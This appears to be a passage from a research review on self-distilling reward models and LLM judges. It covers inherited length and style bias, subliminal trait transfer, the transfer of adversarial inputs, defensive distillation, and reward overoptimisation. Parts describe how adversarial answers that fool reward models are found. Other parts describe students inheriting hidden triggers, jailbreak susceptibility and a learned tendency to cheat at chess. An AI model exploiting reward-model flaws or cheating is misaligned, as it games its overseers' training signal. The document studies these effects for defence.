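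In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) tested this with photographs of five kinds of wading bird. They pasted a small handwritten digit into a corner of some pictures. The digit always matched the species in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. The teacher had never learned to associate the digits with birds, and its accuracy stayed above 97%. The table shows the results for two of its students.

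| Pictures with a digit | Student matches outputs only | Student also matches internal features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 93.6% |
| Half | 83.9% | 91.7% |
| All | 45.6% | 86.4% |

When every picture had a digit, the student that matched only outputs learned to rely on the digit instead of the bird. With a larger teacher and a different kind of student, accuracy fell to 24.0%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Matching internal features greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, raising accuracy to 58.3%.

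When a reward model labels new pairs, even a teacher without a length bias could train a student to prefer long answers if the better answers in those pairs happened to be longer. If the teacher does have a length bias, keeping only labels above a confidence threshold can produce a set in which the preferred answers are mostly longer, as in the earlier example where 82% of the labels favoured the longer answer.

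Other work suggests that self-distillation may pass on a debiased teacher's behaviour relatively well. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight debiasing methods on four datasets. Students often relied on spurious correlations more than their teachers did, but debiasing transferred best between models of similar size. Starting the student from the teacher's weights also helped, but a student that starts this way also inherits every shortcut the teacher still has.

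Lee and Lee's remedy copies the teacher's last layer into the student and trains the rest of the network to produce the features that layer takes as input. It also gives more weight to examples that an ordinary, biased model gets wrong. On the waterbird pictures, the weighting alone raised accuracy on the worst group by more than 16 points. Copying the layer would be simple for a reward model distilled into itself, because the teacher and student have the same architecture, but a teacher that still relied on length would pass that reliance on through its features too.

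In *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer*, Raza, Tariq and Son (2026) use an early version of the teacher as an example of what the student should avoid. Networks often learn simple cues such as texture and background first and rely on them less later. For each picture, the method subtracts the final teacher's internal features from the early teacher's and finds the four directions in which the two differ most. The training loss penalises a student whose features point too strongly along those directions. The method outperformed ordinary distillation on 12 of 13 pairs of image classifiers.

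This works only if the teacher dropped the shortcut as it trained. Their theorem assumes that shortcut features change more than useful ones. A reward model may never stop relying on length, because length keeps predicting human choices throughout training. The early and final models would then both rely on it, and the difference between them would do little to identify it as a shortcut.

### Style bias in distilled reward models and judges

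The most direct evidence on evaluators comes from *RM-Distiller*, which trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on a larger model's judgements. One of its tests was RM-Bench, where the better answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs and the worse answer has it in hard pairs. The table shows results from *RM-Distiller* with GPT-4o as the teacher.

| Evaluator | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
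|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a judge | 83.8% | 48.2% |
| The small model as a judge, before training | 69.6% | 34.3% |
| Small reward model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts | 91.9% | 13.6% |
| Small reward model trained with the full *RM-Distiller* method | 86.4% | 32.2% |
| Small reward model trained on a curated dataset's own pairs and labels | 81.7% | 43.2% |

The reward model trained on plain verdicts chose the worse but more elaborate answer in 86% of hard pairs, compared with 52% for its teacher, GPT-4o. It was also more accurate than GPT-4o on the easy pairs. We would expect both results if the student had learned to reward style much more strongly than its teacher did.

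The training pairs probably contributed a lot to the bias. Their answers came from several models of varying quality, so style and quality may have been correlated. The small model did far better on hard pairs when it trained on a curated dataset, but both the answers and the labels were different in that dataset, so the comparison can't show how much of the bias came from each.

*RM-Distiller* has the teacher correct a rejected answer with as few edits as possible, to weaken the link between style and quality. For a question about finding the last item in a Python list, the edit changes `L[0]` to `L[-1]` and nothing else. The student then compares the two versions, which have almost the same length and format. The method also trains the student on the size of the teacher's preference and preserves its ability to predict text.

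On EvalBiasBench, a set of pairs designed to mislead biased evaluators, the full method raised accuracy from 30.0% to 57.5%. With a different teacher, Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose from 47.5% to 63.8%. The paper reports the effect of each part of the method only on average benchmark scores, so these gains may not come entirely from the edited pairs.

None of this is self-distillation, since the teacher is larger than the student and a different kind of model. But the problem with the pairs could arise with any teacher. A scoring model can't edit answers, so a developer would need a language model to write the edited versions before the reward model labelled them.

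Judges can also inherit a preference for their teacher's writing. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, fine-tuned one small judge on GPT-4's verdicts and written feedback, and another on GPT-3.5's. They tested both on pairs containing a deliberately flawed answer from GPT-4 and a better one from another model. The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer.

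| Training data | Taught by GPT-3.5 | Taught by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoJ-pairwise, all examples | 26.9% | 18.2% |
| AutoJ-pairwise, only where both teachers agreed | 23.0% | 18.0% |
| Preference Collection, all examples | 31.4% | 25.3% |
| Preference Collection, only where both teachers agreed | 32.0% | 24.7% |

The judges taught by GPT-4 were fooled more often, even though they were more accurate on an ordinary benchmark. When Liu and colleagues kept only the examples on which both teachers gave the same verdict, the difference between the judges shrank from 8.7 to 5.0 points on one dataset but grew from 6.1 to 7.3 on the other. Because these verdicts were identical, most of the remaining difference presumably came from the written feedback. In its feedback, GPT-4 tended to praise features common in its own answers, such as citations and depth, and the judge it taught sometimes favoured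 those features even in off-topic answers.

A judge that trains on its own written reasoning could therefore keep a bias even if a developer removed every doubtful verdict. A scoring model produces no written reasoning, so its student can't inherit a bias that way.

Another option is to correct the teacher's scores before the student copies them. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures stylistic biases by counting features such as characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. These features are easy to count, but a correction can fail on answers that differ from those used to fit it. On such answers in *One Bias After Another* (2026), a correction for length raised the rank correlation between length and score from 0.37 to 0.44 in one reward model.

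Removing one shortcut can also make a reward model rely more on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* attributes this to reward models using several correlated features that each carry some information about quality. Distillation might undo even a perfect correction for length. As with Lee and Lee's debiased teachers, the student could relearn the shortcut from pairs in which longer answers are usually better.

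### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer could go further and make both answers in every pair equal in length and format. In a linear reward model with a separate weight for each feature, the labels would then contain no information about the teacher's length bias. Neural networks are different because the same weights serve many purposes, and a student can acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning.

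*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the original finding. A language model that preferred a certain animal generated other text, such as number sequences, and the researchers removed any mention of the animal. Another copy of the same model developed the same preference after training on that text.

A network with two weights, p and q, shows how a student can acquire a preference for length from examples that don't involve length. Both weights start at zero. The network's preference for length is p, and its score on an unrelated prompt is p + q. Training the teacher to prefer longer responses raises its p to 1, which also raises its score on the unrelated prompt to 1. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to match that score. Gradient descent moves p and q equally because they affect the score equally, so both end at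 0.5, and the student has half the teacher's preference for length. If the preference for length were p − q instead, the same training would give the student no preference for length.

The general argument works in the same way. Let d be the difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights, and let g be the gradient of the output on some prompt. If d is small, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about g·d, and the student's first training step is proportional to (g·d)g. The part of that step in the direction of d is proportional to

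(g·d)²

which is never negative. Whatever the prompt, the step moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it no further away along that direction. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small gradient step, the student's step also moves it towards the trait or has no first-order effect on it. Real training takes many larger steps, so the argument shows why transfer is possible without guaranteeing it.

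In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" had nearly the same effect as adding a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. The student learned a similar vector from the teacher's numbers. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers, the preference almost completely failed to transfer. Resetting the student along its own learned vector removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. A preference for an animal did not transfer if that animal's vector had no effect on the model's stated preferences.

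This account may explain which traits pass on, but studies disagree about when transfer occurs. Blank and colleagues concluded that it requires an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight, and occurs only when training is restricted to a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues later observed transfer with an ordinary optimiser that updated the whole network.

They also showed that the teacher and student do not need to share weights. They trained many pairs of small language models and counted a transfer when the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did. The table shows results for Pythia models, except for the last row, which pairs Pythia with OLMo models. "Initial weights" are the random weights before pretraining.

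| Teacher and student | Runs with transfer | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

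Transfer therefore doesn't require shared weights, but they make it much stronger. A self-distilled reward model usually starts from the same pretrained weights as its teacher, as in the first row. Soft labels also transferred preferences more consistently than hard labels, and with less training. Some of that effect came from the small probabilities the teacher gave to animal names. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from the loss, transfer fell sharply but did not disappear in models that shared weights.

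*Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer of the teacher's preference in only one of four models when that preference came from a prompt. But *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) transferred more complex traits, including new skills and a tendency to cheat at chess, although the students acquired them less fully than their teachers had.

Evaluators can also pass on traits. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that a biased judge can transmit traits to a neutral model through preference labels, and *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports transfer through a judge's scores. In both cases, the student learns from the judge's feedback but is not a new copy of the judge. None of these studies distils a reward model into itself, so it remains unknown whether a length bias would survive training on pairs of equal length.

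The gradient argument assumes that the teacher and student start out as identical networks, but developers usually give a scoring model a new last layer. If the teacher and student get different random last layers, the same prompt produces different gradients, g and g′, and the squared term becomes (g·d)(g′·d). This product can be negative, in which case the student might move away from the teacher's trait. A judge normally keeps its original last layer, so the argument applies to it more directly.

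## Whether inputs built to fool the teacher also fool the student

An adversarial input is one that somebody has found by searching for a model's mistakes, such as a photograph with tiny changes that make a classifier mislabel it, or a poor answer that a reward model scores highly. Length bias, by contrast, also affects ordinary answers. In tests on image classifiers, inputs that fooled a teacher usually fooled its students somewhat more often than they fooled independent control models. Students inherit robustness to such inputs less reliably than they inherit the vulnerability, and one well-known form of self-distillation appeared to make models robust without doing so.

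### How a student can copy a weakness

A student that matches the teacher's soft labels tends to copy its decision boundary, because those labels reflect how far each example lies from the boundary. The boundary's position determines which small changes to an input flip the verdict. In a linear reward model, the most effective edit of a given size changes each feature in proportion to its weight. In the ridge regression example, the teacher's weights were 0.90 for length and 0.50 for a factual check, and the student's were 0.81 and 0.25. An edit of total size 1 designed for the teacher raises the teacher's score by 1.03 and the student's by 0.83. An edit of the same size designed for the student would raise the student's score by 0.85. The attack transfers almost fully because the two sets of weights point in nearly the same direction.

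Neural networks can differ in many directions that the training examples never explore, so the match may be much looser. Ojha and colleagues measured the match on ImageNet. They slightly altered 5,000 test photographs to fool the teacher, and about 85% of them changed its prediction. They then tested students and independent controls on the photographs that had fooled the teacher. The table shows the percentage that fooled each network. ResNet and VGG are families of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters.

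| Network under attack | Student design | Control | Student matches soft labels | Student matches internal features (two methods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, ResNet50 | ResNet18 | 44.2 | 52.0 | 48.3, 50.5 |
| Teacher, VGG19 | VGG11 | 62.3 | 69.7 | 79.8, 70.5 |
| Teacher, VGG19 | ResNet18 | 36.2 | 43.0 | 47.7, 49.0 |
| Teacher, a transformer | ResNet18 | 21.9 | 21.6 | 23.3, 23.5 |
| Unrelated ResNet18 | VGG11, taught by VGG19 | 69.0 | 70.5 | 70.7, 70.6 |

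In the first row, the images fooled the control 44.2% of the time and the distilled students 48% to 52% of the time. Most of a student's vulnerability is therefore general, and only the excess over the control is inherited, since networks that learn from the same photographs share many weaknesses whether or not one taught the other. The control resisted the other 55.8% of the images, and distillation on soft labels reduced that share by about a seventh.

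The excess comes from weaknesses the students picked up from their own teacher, rather than from distillation making networks easier to fool in general. The gap nearly disappears in the last row, where the images were designed for a network that had taught none of the students.

Inheritance also seems to depend on how similar the teacher's and student's designs are. Ojha and colleagues found almost none when the teacher was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and the student was convolutional. A self-distilled reward model has exactly its teacher's design, so inheritance should be near its strongest. Inheritance didn't depend on better accuracy, since images built to fool the teacher fooled some students more often than the control even when those students were no more accurate.

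Studies of language models cover somewhat different weaknesses. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a small language model to write "tha" instead of "the" and found that its students repeated the error more as the mixing weight rose. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers that refused requests whenever a hidden trigger appeared. Students trained on the teacher's sampled text picked up little of this behaviour, but students trained to match its token probabilities could pick up substantially more. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that distillation makes prompts that defeat one language model's safety training more likely to work on another.

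These results suggest that hard labels might pass on fewer of a reward model's hidden weaknesses than soft labels do. But hard labels also turn slight preferences into firm ones, so switching to them might replace one flaw with another.

### A defence that hid the weakness

Early results suggested that self-distillation could protect a network against adversarial inputs. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained an image classifier at a high temperature, then trained a second network of the same design on the classifier's soft labels at the same temperature. They used the second network at temperature 1. This method, called defensive distillation, cut the success rate of their attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. A follow-up, *On the Effectiveness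 of Defensive Distillation* (2016), reported that the defence also worked against a second kind of attack.

One reason to doubt that distillation made the student more robust was that, as Papernot and colleagues acknowledged, an ideal training procedure would make the student identical to its teacher. Any added robustness therefore had to come from imperfect copying. They argued that soft labels produced a smoother classifier, meaning that small changes to the input changed its output less. Their main evidence was that the gradients attackers follow were up to 10³⁰ times smaller after distillation.

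The gradients had shrunk for a different reason. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, point out that a network trained at a temperature of 100 learns raw scores about 100 times larger to compensate. When it then runs at a temperature of 1, nothing scales those scores back down. They measured an average score size of 5.8 in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. (In ordinary distillation the teacher trains at a temperature of 1, so a student that copies it perfectly has normal-sized scores.)

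The Bradley-Terry formula shows why this hides a weakness. The slope of the predicted probability P with respect to the score gap is

P · (1 − P)

For a gap of 2, P is 88% and the slope is 0.105. If every score is 100 times larger, the gap is 200 and the slope is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. An attack that follows the slope then has no direction to follow. But the edit needed to reverse the verdict is the same size as before, because the gap and the effect of each edit are both 100 times larger.

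After Carlini and Wagner adapted the attack to the inflated scores, it succeeded on 96.4% of the digits and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% for an ordinary network, although they note that this comparison is a little unfair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks. Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), reports 100% success with three stronger attacks. When they repeated the original test at different temperatures, the old attack's success rate fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 0.5% at 100, but the size of the change that the new attack needed was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). A simple one-step attack still failed after a similar correction, and they couldn't explain why.

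Carlini and Wagner then attacked the distilled network without using its gradients. Inputs that strongly fooled an ordinary network also fooled the distilled one, and for the strongest inputs the transfer rate reached 100%. They therefore recommend testing any defence by attacking the defended model directly with a powerful method and by checking whether inputs built against an undefended model transfer to it.

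The second test is still useful. According to *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning resist direct gradient attacks, but inputs built on models trained with ordinary supervised learning cut accuracy to below 10% in most cases. Inputs built on the reinforcement-learning models transferred much less well, and every target model's accuracy stayed above 40%.

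A self-distilled reward model's apparent resistance to attacks calls for the same scepticism. If an attack works on the teacher but fails on the student, the reason may only be that the student has wider score gaps, since earlier experiments showed that students are sometimes more confident than their teachers. A flattened probability curve would give little protection in practice, because a chatbot in training learns from the scores of the answers it tries and doesn't need the reward model's gradient.

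### When a student keeps its teacher's robustness

Adversarial training makes a network robust by including attacked inputs, with correct labels, in its training data. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) tested whether plain distillation on unaltered images preserves this robustness. In the table, robust accuracy is accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 photographs.

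| Teacher | Student | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet18 | ResNet18 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet18 | ResNet18 | 44.5% | 40.1% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| Adversarially trained wide network | MobileNetV2 | 45.8% | 5.5% |
| Wide network with a different adversarial training method | MobileNetV2 | 56.6% | 21.7% |

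The first two rows use the same design for teacher and student. Self-distillation didn't make the student robust when the teacher wasn't, but it preserved nine-tenths of the robustness that the teacher had gained from adversarial training, even though the student never trained on an attacked image. The last two rows show that a robust teacher doesn't always produce a robust student.

In *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained teacher had 59.4% robust accuracy, but a student trained from it by plain distillation had 1.5%. A network of the same design as the student, trained without a teacher, had 2.0%, so plain distillation transferred none of the teacher's robustness.

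Much of the disagreement probably comes from the mixing weight. Goldblum and colleagues gave all of the weight to the teacher's labels, while Shao and colleagues gave half to the true labels. In one nearly matched case, both studies trained a MobileNetV2 student on CIFAR-10 with what appears to be the same wide teacher. The student's robust accuracy was 21.7% with full weight on the teacher's labels and 6.0% with half, while its accuracy on unaltered photographs rose from 85.6% to 92.6%. Training on the true labels rewards any pattern that predicts the class, including fragile patterns that the robust teacher had learned to ignore.

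In a harder test on CIFAR-100, Goldblum and colleagues found that putting just 5% of the training weight on the true labels raised a student's ordinary accuracy from 25.5% to 75.9%, while its robust accuracy fell from 1.3% to 0.02%. But even 1.3% was far below the teacher's 28.4%, so the dataset and the pairing of teacher and student designs must matter too.

Mixing in the original human labels slows the reward model's drift towards favoring longer responses, but it might also erase the robustness gained from adversarial training.

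Shao and colleagues addressed this by training the student to match how the teacher's loss responds to small input changes, as well as its outputs. Suppose the teacher prefers an answer by 2 points and an edit of size 1 can reduce that lead by at most 1 point. Reversing the verdict then takes an edit of at least size 2. A student with the same 2-point lead matches the soft label perfectly, but if an edit of size 1 can reduce its lead by 10 points, an edit of size 0.2 is enough. Matching the teacher's sensitivity to edits prevents this difference. It raised the ImageNet student's robust accuracy from 1.5% to 37.5% but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 66.3% to 54.2%. The method would be harder to apply to a reward model because written answers change a word at a time, whereas a pixel can change by any small amount.

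A student can also train on attacked inputs directly, with the teacher's soft labels as targets. Stronger teachers don't reliably help here either. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025), a teacher with 73.7% robust accuracy produced a student with 44.1%, while a teacher with 56.9% produced one with 52.2%. Transferability, the share of attacks built on the student that also work on the teacher, predicted the results better than teacher strength did. It was 98% for the weaker teacher and 20% for the stronger one. The stronger teacher stayed very confident on inputs that confused the student, and the student overfitted, becoming more robust on its training images and less robust on new ones.

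*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) traces this overfitting to 5,217 training photographs that all 60 of the paper's ResNet18 models misclassified under attack. It proves, for a simple two-layer network, that a teacher's confident labels on such examples force the student to memorise noise, whereas uncertain labels let the student ignore those examples.

In self-distillation the teacher has no more capacity than the student, but it may have memorised noise. Lee and Chung distilled a network into another of the same design and found that a teacher taken from early in training reduced the student's overfitting, while one taken from the end of training made it worse. Many pairs in preference data may have no learnable answer, such as those on which annotators split three to two, so stopping the teacher's training early might also reduce overfitting in a student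 reward model.

### Weaknesses specific to one reward model

The right search can easily find weaknesses in real reward models. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) introduced Adv-RM, which trains a language model to write answers that a target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly. They tested it on three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, and human judges confirmed that 79% to 100% of the attacks had worked.

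Each of the three models had its own weakness. One, for example, gave high scores to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one of the models transferred weakly to the others, and attacks didn't transfer at all between the two Nemotron models.

This result is limited evidence that a new reward model will escape an old one's flaws, because the search partly guarantees it. The method looks for answers that a second reward model scores low, and one of the three models had served as that second model in the attacks on the other two. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss answers that every reward model overrates. *JevAdvBench* (2026) searched without this restriction and found much more overlap. Inputs designed to mislead one text-based decision model reversed between 34.0% and 51.7% of the correct decisions of eight other models. The model that was most consistent under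 harmless rewording still had 45.5% of its correct decisions reversed, so consistency on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to this weakness.

A more controlled experiment by Bukharin and colleagues is closer to self-distillation. They trained two reward models from the same pretrained language model on the same data, changing only the random seed that set the order of the examples. For all 128 test prompts, the search still found answers that the target scored above average and the gold evaluator placed among the very worst. Two reward models can therefore start from the same pretrained weights and train on the same data without sharing all their weaknesses. The experiment can't show how many weaknesses they do share, because the search was designed to find differences.

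The second of those models is in effect an independent control for the first. A student trained on the first model's soft labels would have the same pretrained weights and data as both, plus information about the first model's particular mistakes. If answers that fool the first model but not the second also fool the student, the student has picked up the weakness through the labels. No study covered here has run this test on reward models.

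In the subliminal learning experiments, traits passed from teacher to student far more often when both started from the same pretrained model. A student that shares its teacher's starting weights might therefore copy the teacher's weaknesses more fully than Ojha and colleagues' image classifiers did. But the control would start from those weights too and inherit any errors that come from pretraining, which would limit how much more often the student could be fooled than the control. If the teacher's adversarial answers fooled the control 90% of the time and the student 95% of the time, the difference would be only five points, but the student would resist half as many of those answers as the control.

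Bukharin and colleagues also repaired the weaknesses they found by adding about 1,000 pairs, each with an ordinary answer labeled better than an adversarial one, and retraining the reward model from scratch. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. The average RewardBench score barely changed, from 83.3 to 84.0, so it would have been hard to detect either the weakness or the repair from that benchmark. The improvement came from the new pairs and their labels, which plain self-distillation doesn't supply. The image experiments suggest that later distilling the repaired model on ordinary pairs alone could undo some of the repair, especially if human labels are mixed in. Keeping the adversarial pairs in the student's training data would be an easy precaution.

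## What happens when answers are optimised against the student

Ordinary training can exploit a reward model's mistakes even when no attacker is searching for them. It shifts a chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly, including some that it overrates. Early in training, most of the gain in score usually reflects better answers. As the chatbot moves further from the answers in the preference data, errors make up more of the gain. Past the point of overoptimisation, the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. Even if a student and its teacher are equally accurate on ordinary answers, chatbots trained against them could reach that point at very different times.

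### The gold-evaluator experiment

Tracking the true quality of answers through a whole training run would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced the human judges with a fixed reward model, the gold evaluator. They used it to label the training data for another reward model, the proxy. They then optimised answers against the proxy and scored them with the gold evaluator.

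They measured how far the chatbot had moved by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original. This is the average logarithm of how much likelier the new chatbot is than the original to give the answers it gives. At a KL of 3, it is typically about 20 times likelier. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d · (α − β·log d), where d = √KL

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gold score peaks at log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for instance, it gains 1.79 points by a KL of 20, then returns to its starting value by a KL of 148. Raising β to 0.5 moves the peak to a KL of 7.4 and reduces the gain to 1.36 points. If self-distillation made a reward model easier to exploit, its curve might change in this way.

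Gao and colleagues found that large chatbots overoptimised about as much as small ones. A KL penalty raised the proxy's score at a given distance but didn't measurably improve the gold score. Both results suggest that the peak depends mostly on the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) report that the same curve also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on preference pairs. Correcting for length in those methods did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

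### Best-of-n and the scale of the scores

The simplest way to optimise answers is best-of-n, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The picked answers differ from the chatbot's usual ones by

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation ranks every answer the chatbot could give to a prompt by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the best of n falls at position u with density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over best-of-n answers gives the formula. If answers can repeat or tie, the true distance may be smaller, so *Helping or Herding?* treats the formula as an upper bound.

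Picking the best of 16 answers gives a KL of 1.8, the best of 64 gives 3.2, and the best of 8,192 gives 8.0. Reinforcement learning can pass 200, and best-of-n would need about 10⁸⁷ answers to match that. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs more KL for the same amount of optimisation, so KL values from the two methods aren't directly comparable. Still, a student that does well in a best-of-64 test could easily fail in a long training run.

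Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so if self-distillation doubles every score, the same answer wins. With a penalty of λ times the KL, reinforcement learning ideally ends at

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(score/λ)

The size of the scores matters here. Suppose a chatbot gives two answers equally often, the teacher scores one of them 0.85 points higher, and λ is 0.5. After training against the teacher, the chatbot gives that answer 85% of the time. If the student doubles the gap, training against the student raises the share to 97% and the KL from 0.26 to 0.55.

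This extra movement can cause overoptimisation even if the student has no new errors. When scores follow a normal distribution, doubling them doubles d. On the curve with β = 0.4, a developer who tunes λ so that training against the teacher ends at the peak gets a gain of 1.79. Training against the student with the same λ goes twice as far and ends with a gain of 1.10, although the two models rank all answers identically.

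A developer who replaces a teacher with its student should therefore retune the penalty, especially since students in language tasks were often more confident than their teachers. A student with narrower score gaps could also mislead the developer, because it moves the chatbot less and so may look safer than its teacher even if it ranks the same bad answers at the top.

### Retraining adds no comparisons

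Gao and colleagues had no clean law for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved a limit on the gain in true quality:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, σ is the spread of quality among answers, and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. With σ = 1, p = 1% and M = 10,000, the limit rises with K until K reaches 5.3, then stays at 3.26. Another 10,000 comparisons would raise this maximum only to 3.46.

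Part of the limit depends on M because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data carry no information about any other answer, so no method can do better than finding the best of those 2pM. If quality is normally distributed, the expected gap between the best of them and the average grows very slowly as their number increases.

The proof holds however the developer turns the comparisons into a reward model. It should therefore also cover a self-distilled student, because the teacher's labels contain no information about quality beyond the original M comparisons. If so, a student can get closer to the limit than a teacher that used the comparisons inefficiently, but it can't raise the limit. The limit is higher for real reward models, because the theorem assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of every other and leaves out what a model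 learned in pretraining.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold evaluator and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased M from 600 to 300,000, picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, and recorded the highest gold score for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better than √(log M) when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that growth is slow than that it follows √(log M) exactly.

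### Judges that are accurate but easy to exploit

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran a similar study with judges. Their gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes, and it was right 79% of the time. They used its verdicts to train smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and then trained chatbots to write stories that those judges preferred. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first.

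Their training method, online direct preference optimisation, has the chatbot write new pairs of stories throughout training and makes the preferred story in each pair more likely. The method uses which story the judge prefers but not how confident the judge is, so replacing the teacher with a student that differed only in being more confident would not change the training here either.

One run shows overoptimisation clearly. Between steps 320 and 460 of training against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the chatbot's Elo rating from that judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. These changes imply that the later chatbot's story would win about 72% of comparisons under the training judge, while the earlier one's would win about 85% under the gold evaluator.

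The judge's accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict this. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than verdict-only judges at every size, yet verdict-only judges produced the better chatbot in seven of eight matched comparisons. More training could also make a judge less useful. One reasoning judge produced a better chatbot after 250 training steps, when it was 79.2% accurate, than after 300 steps, when it was 82.3% accurate. Which pairs the judge gets wrong matters as well as how many, because the chatbot keeps writing new kinds of pairs and the judge may be wrong on those. A self-distilled student with higher test accuracy than its teacher could therefore still provide a worse training signal.

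Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to their 16 runs that is linear in the logarithms of the judge's size and the chatbot's size. In this fit, a chatbot trained with a verdict-only judge gained 136 Elo points for each doubling of the judge's size and 176 for each doubling of its own. With reasoning judges, the gains were 116 and 119. The fit explains 95.2% of the variation, but it uses six coefficients for 16 runs, so it describes those runs and doesn't establish a general law. A self-distilled student is the same size as its teacher, so it would get none of the gain from a larger judge.

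The gold evaluator also has flaws. In one run with a verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories from the chatbot's best stage began with the same line, and the gold evaluator still rated them highly. A different, much larger judge compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the one from the verdict-only runs in 42 of them, which is close to chance.

### Asking the student for a second opinion

Developers sometimes guard against overoptimisation by checking one reward model's highest-scoring answers with another. *Helping or Herding?* shows how much this check depends on where the second model came from. The researchers pretrained the same language model five times with different random seeds, then turned each version into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. On ordinary test pairs, the 25 were almost equally accurate, with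 a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less.

One reward model then picked the best of n summaries, and the others scored its choice. The table shows the average scores for reward models with 3 billion parameters.

| Reward model giving the score | n = 1 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that picked the summary | 0.67 | 2.45 | 2.88 |
| Others from the same pretraining run | 0.67 | 2.26 | 2.63 |
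| Others from different pretraining runs | 0.67 | 2.02 | 2.35 |

At n = 64, the summaries a reward model picked scored 2.21 points higher by its own measure. The gain was 89% as large when scored by models from the same pretraining run, and 76% as large when scored by models from other runs. The difference suggests that reward models from the same run share errors and overrate the same top answers. They also agreed more often on which of 16 summaries was best, 57% of the time compared with 40% for models from different runs. The pattern was similar at all three model sizes.

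Averaging several reward models helped most when they came from different pretraining runs. The next table shows results for a chatbot that the researchers trained to be helpful, using the smallest reward models. A larger reward model scored its answers.

| Source of the reward | Strong KL penalty (0.1) | Weak KL penalty (0.025) |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.43 | −0.35 |
| Average of five, same pretraining run | 1.50 | 0.04 |
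| Average of five, different pretraining runs | 1.51 | 1.22 |

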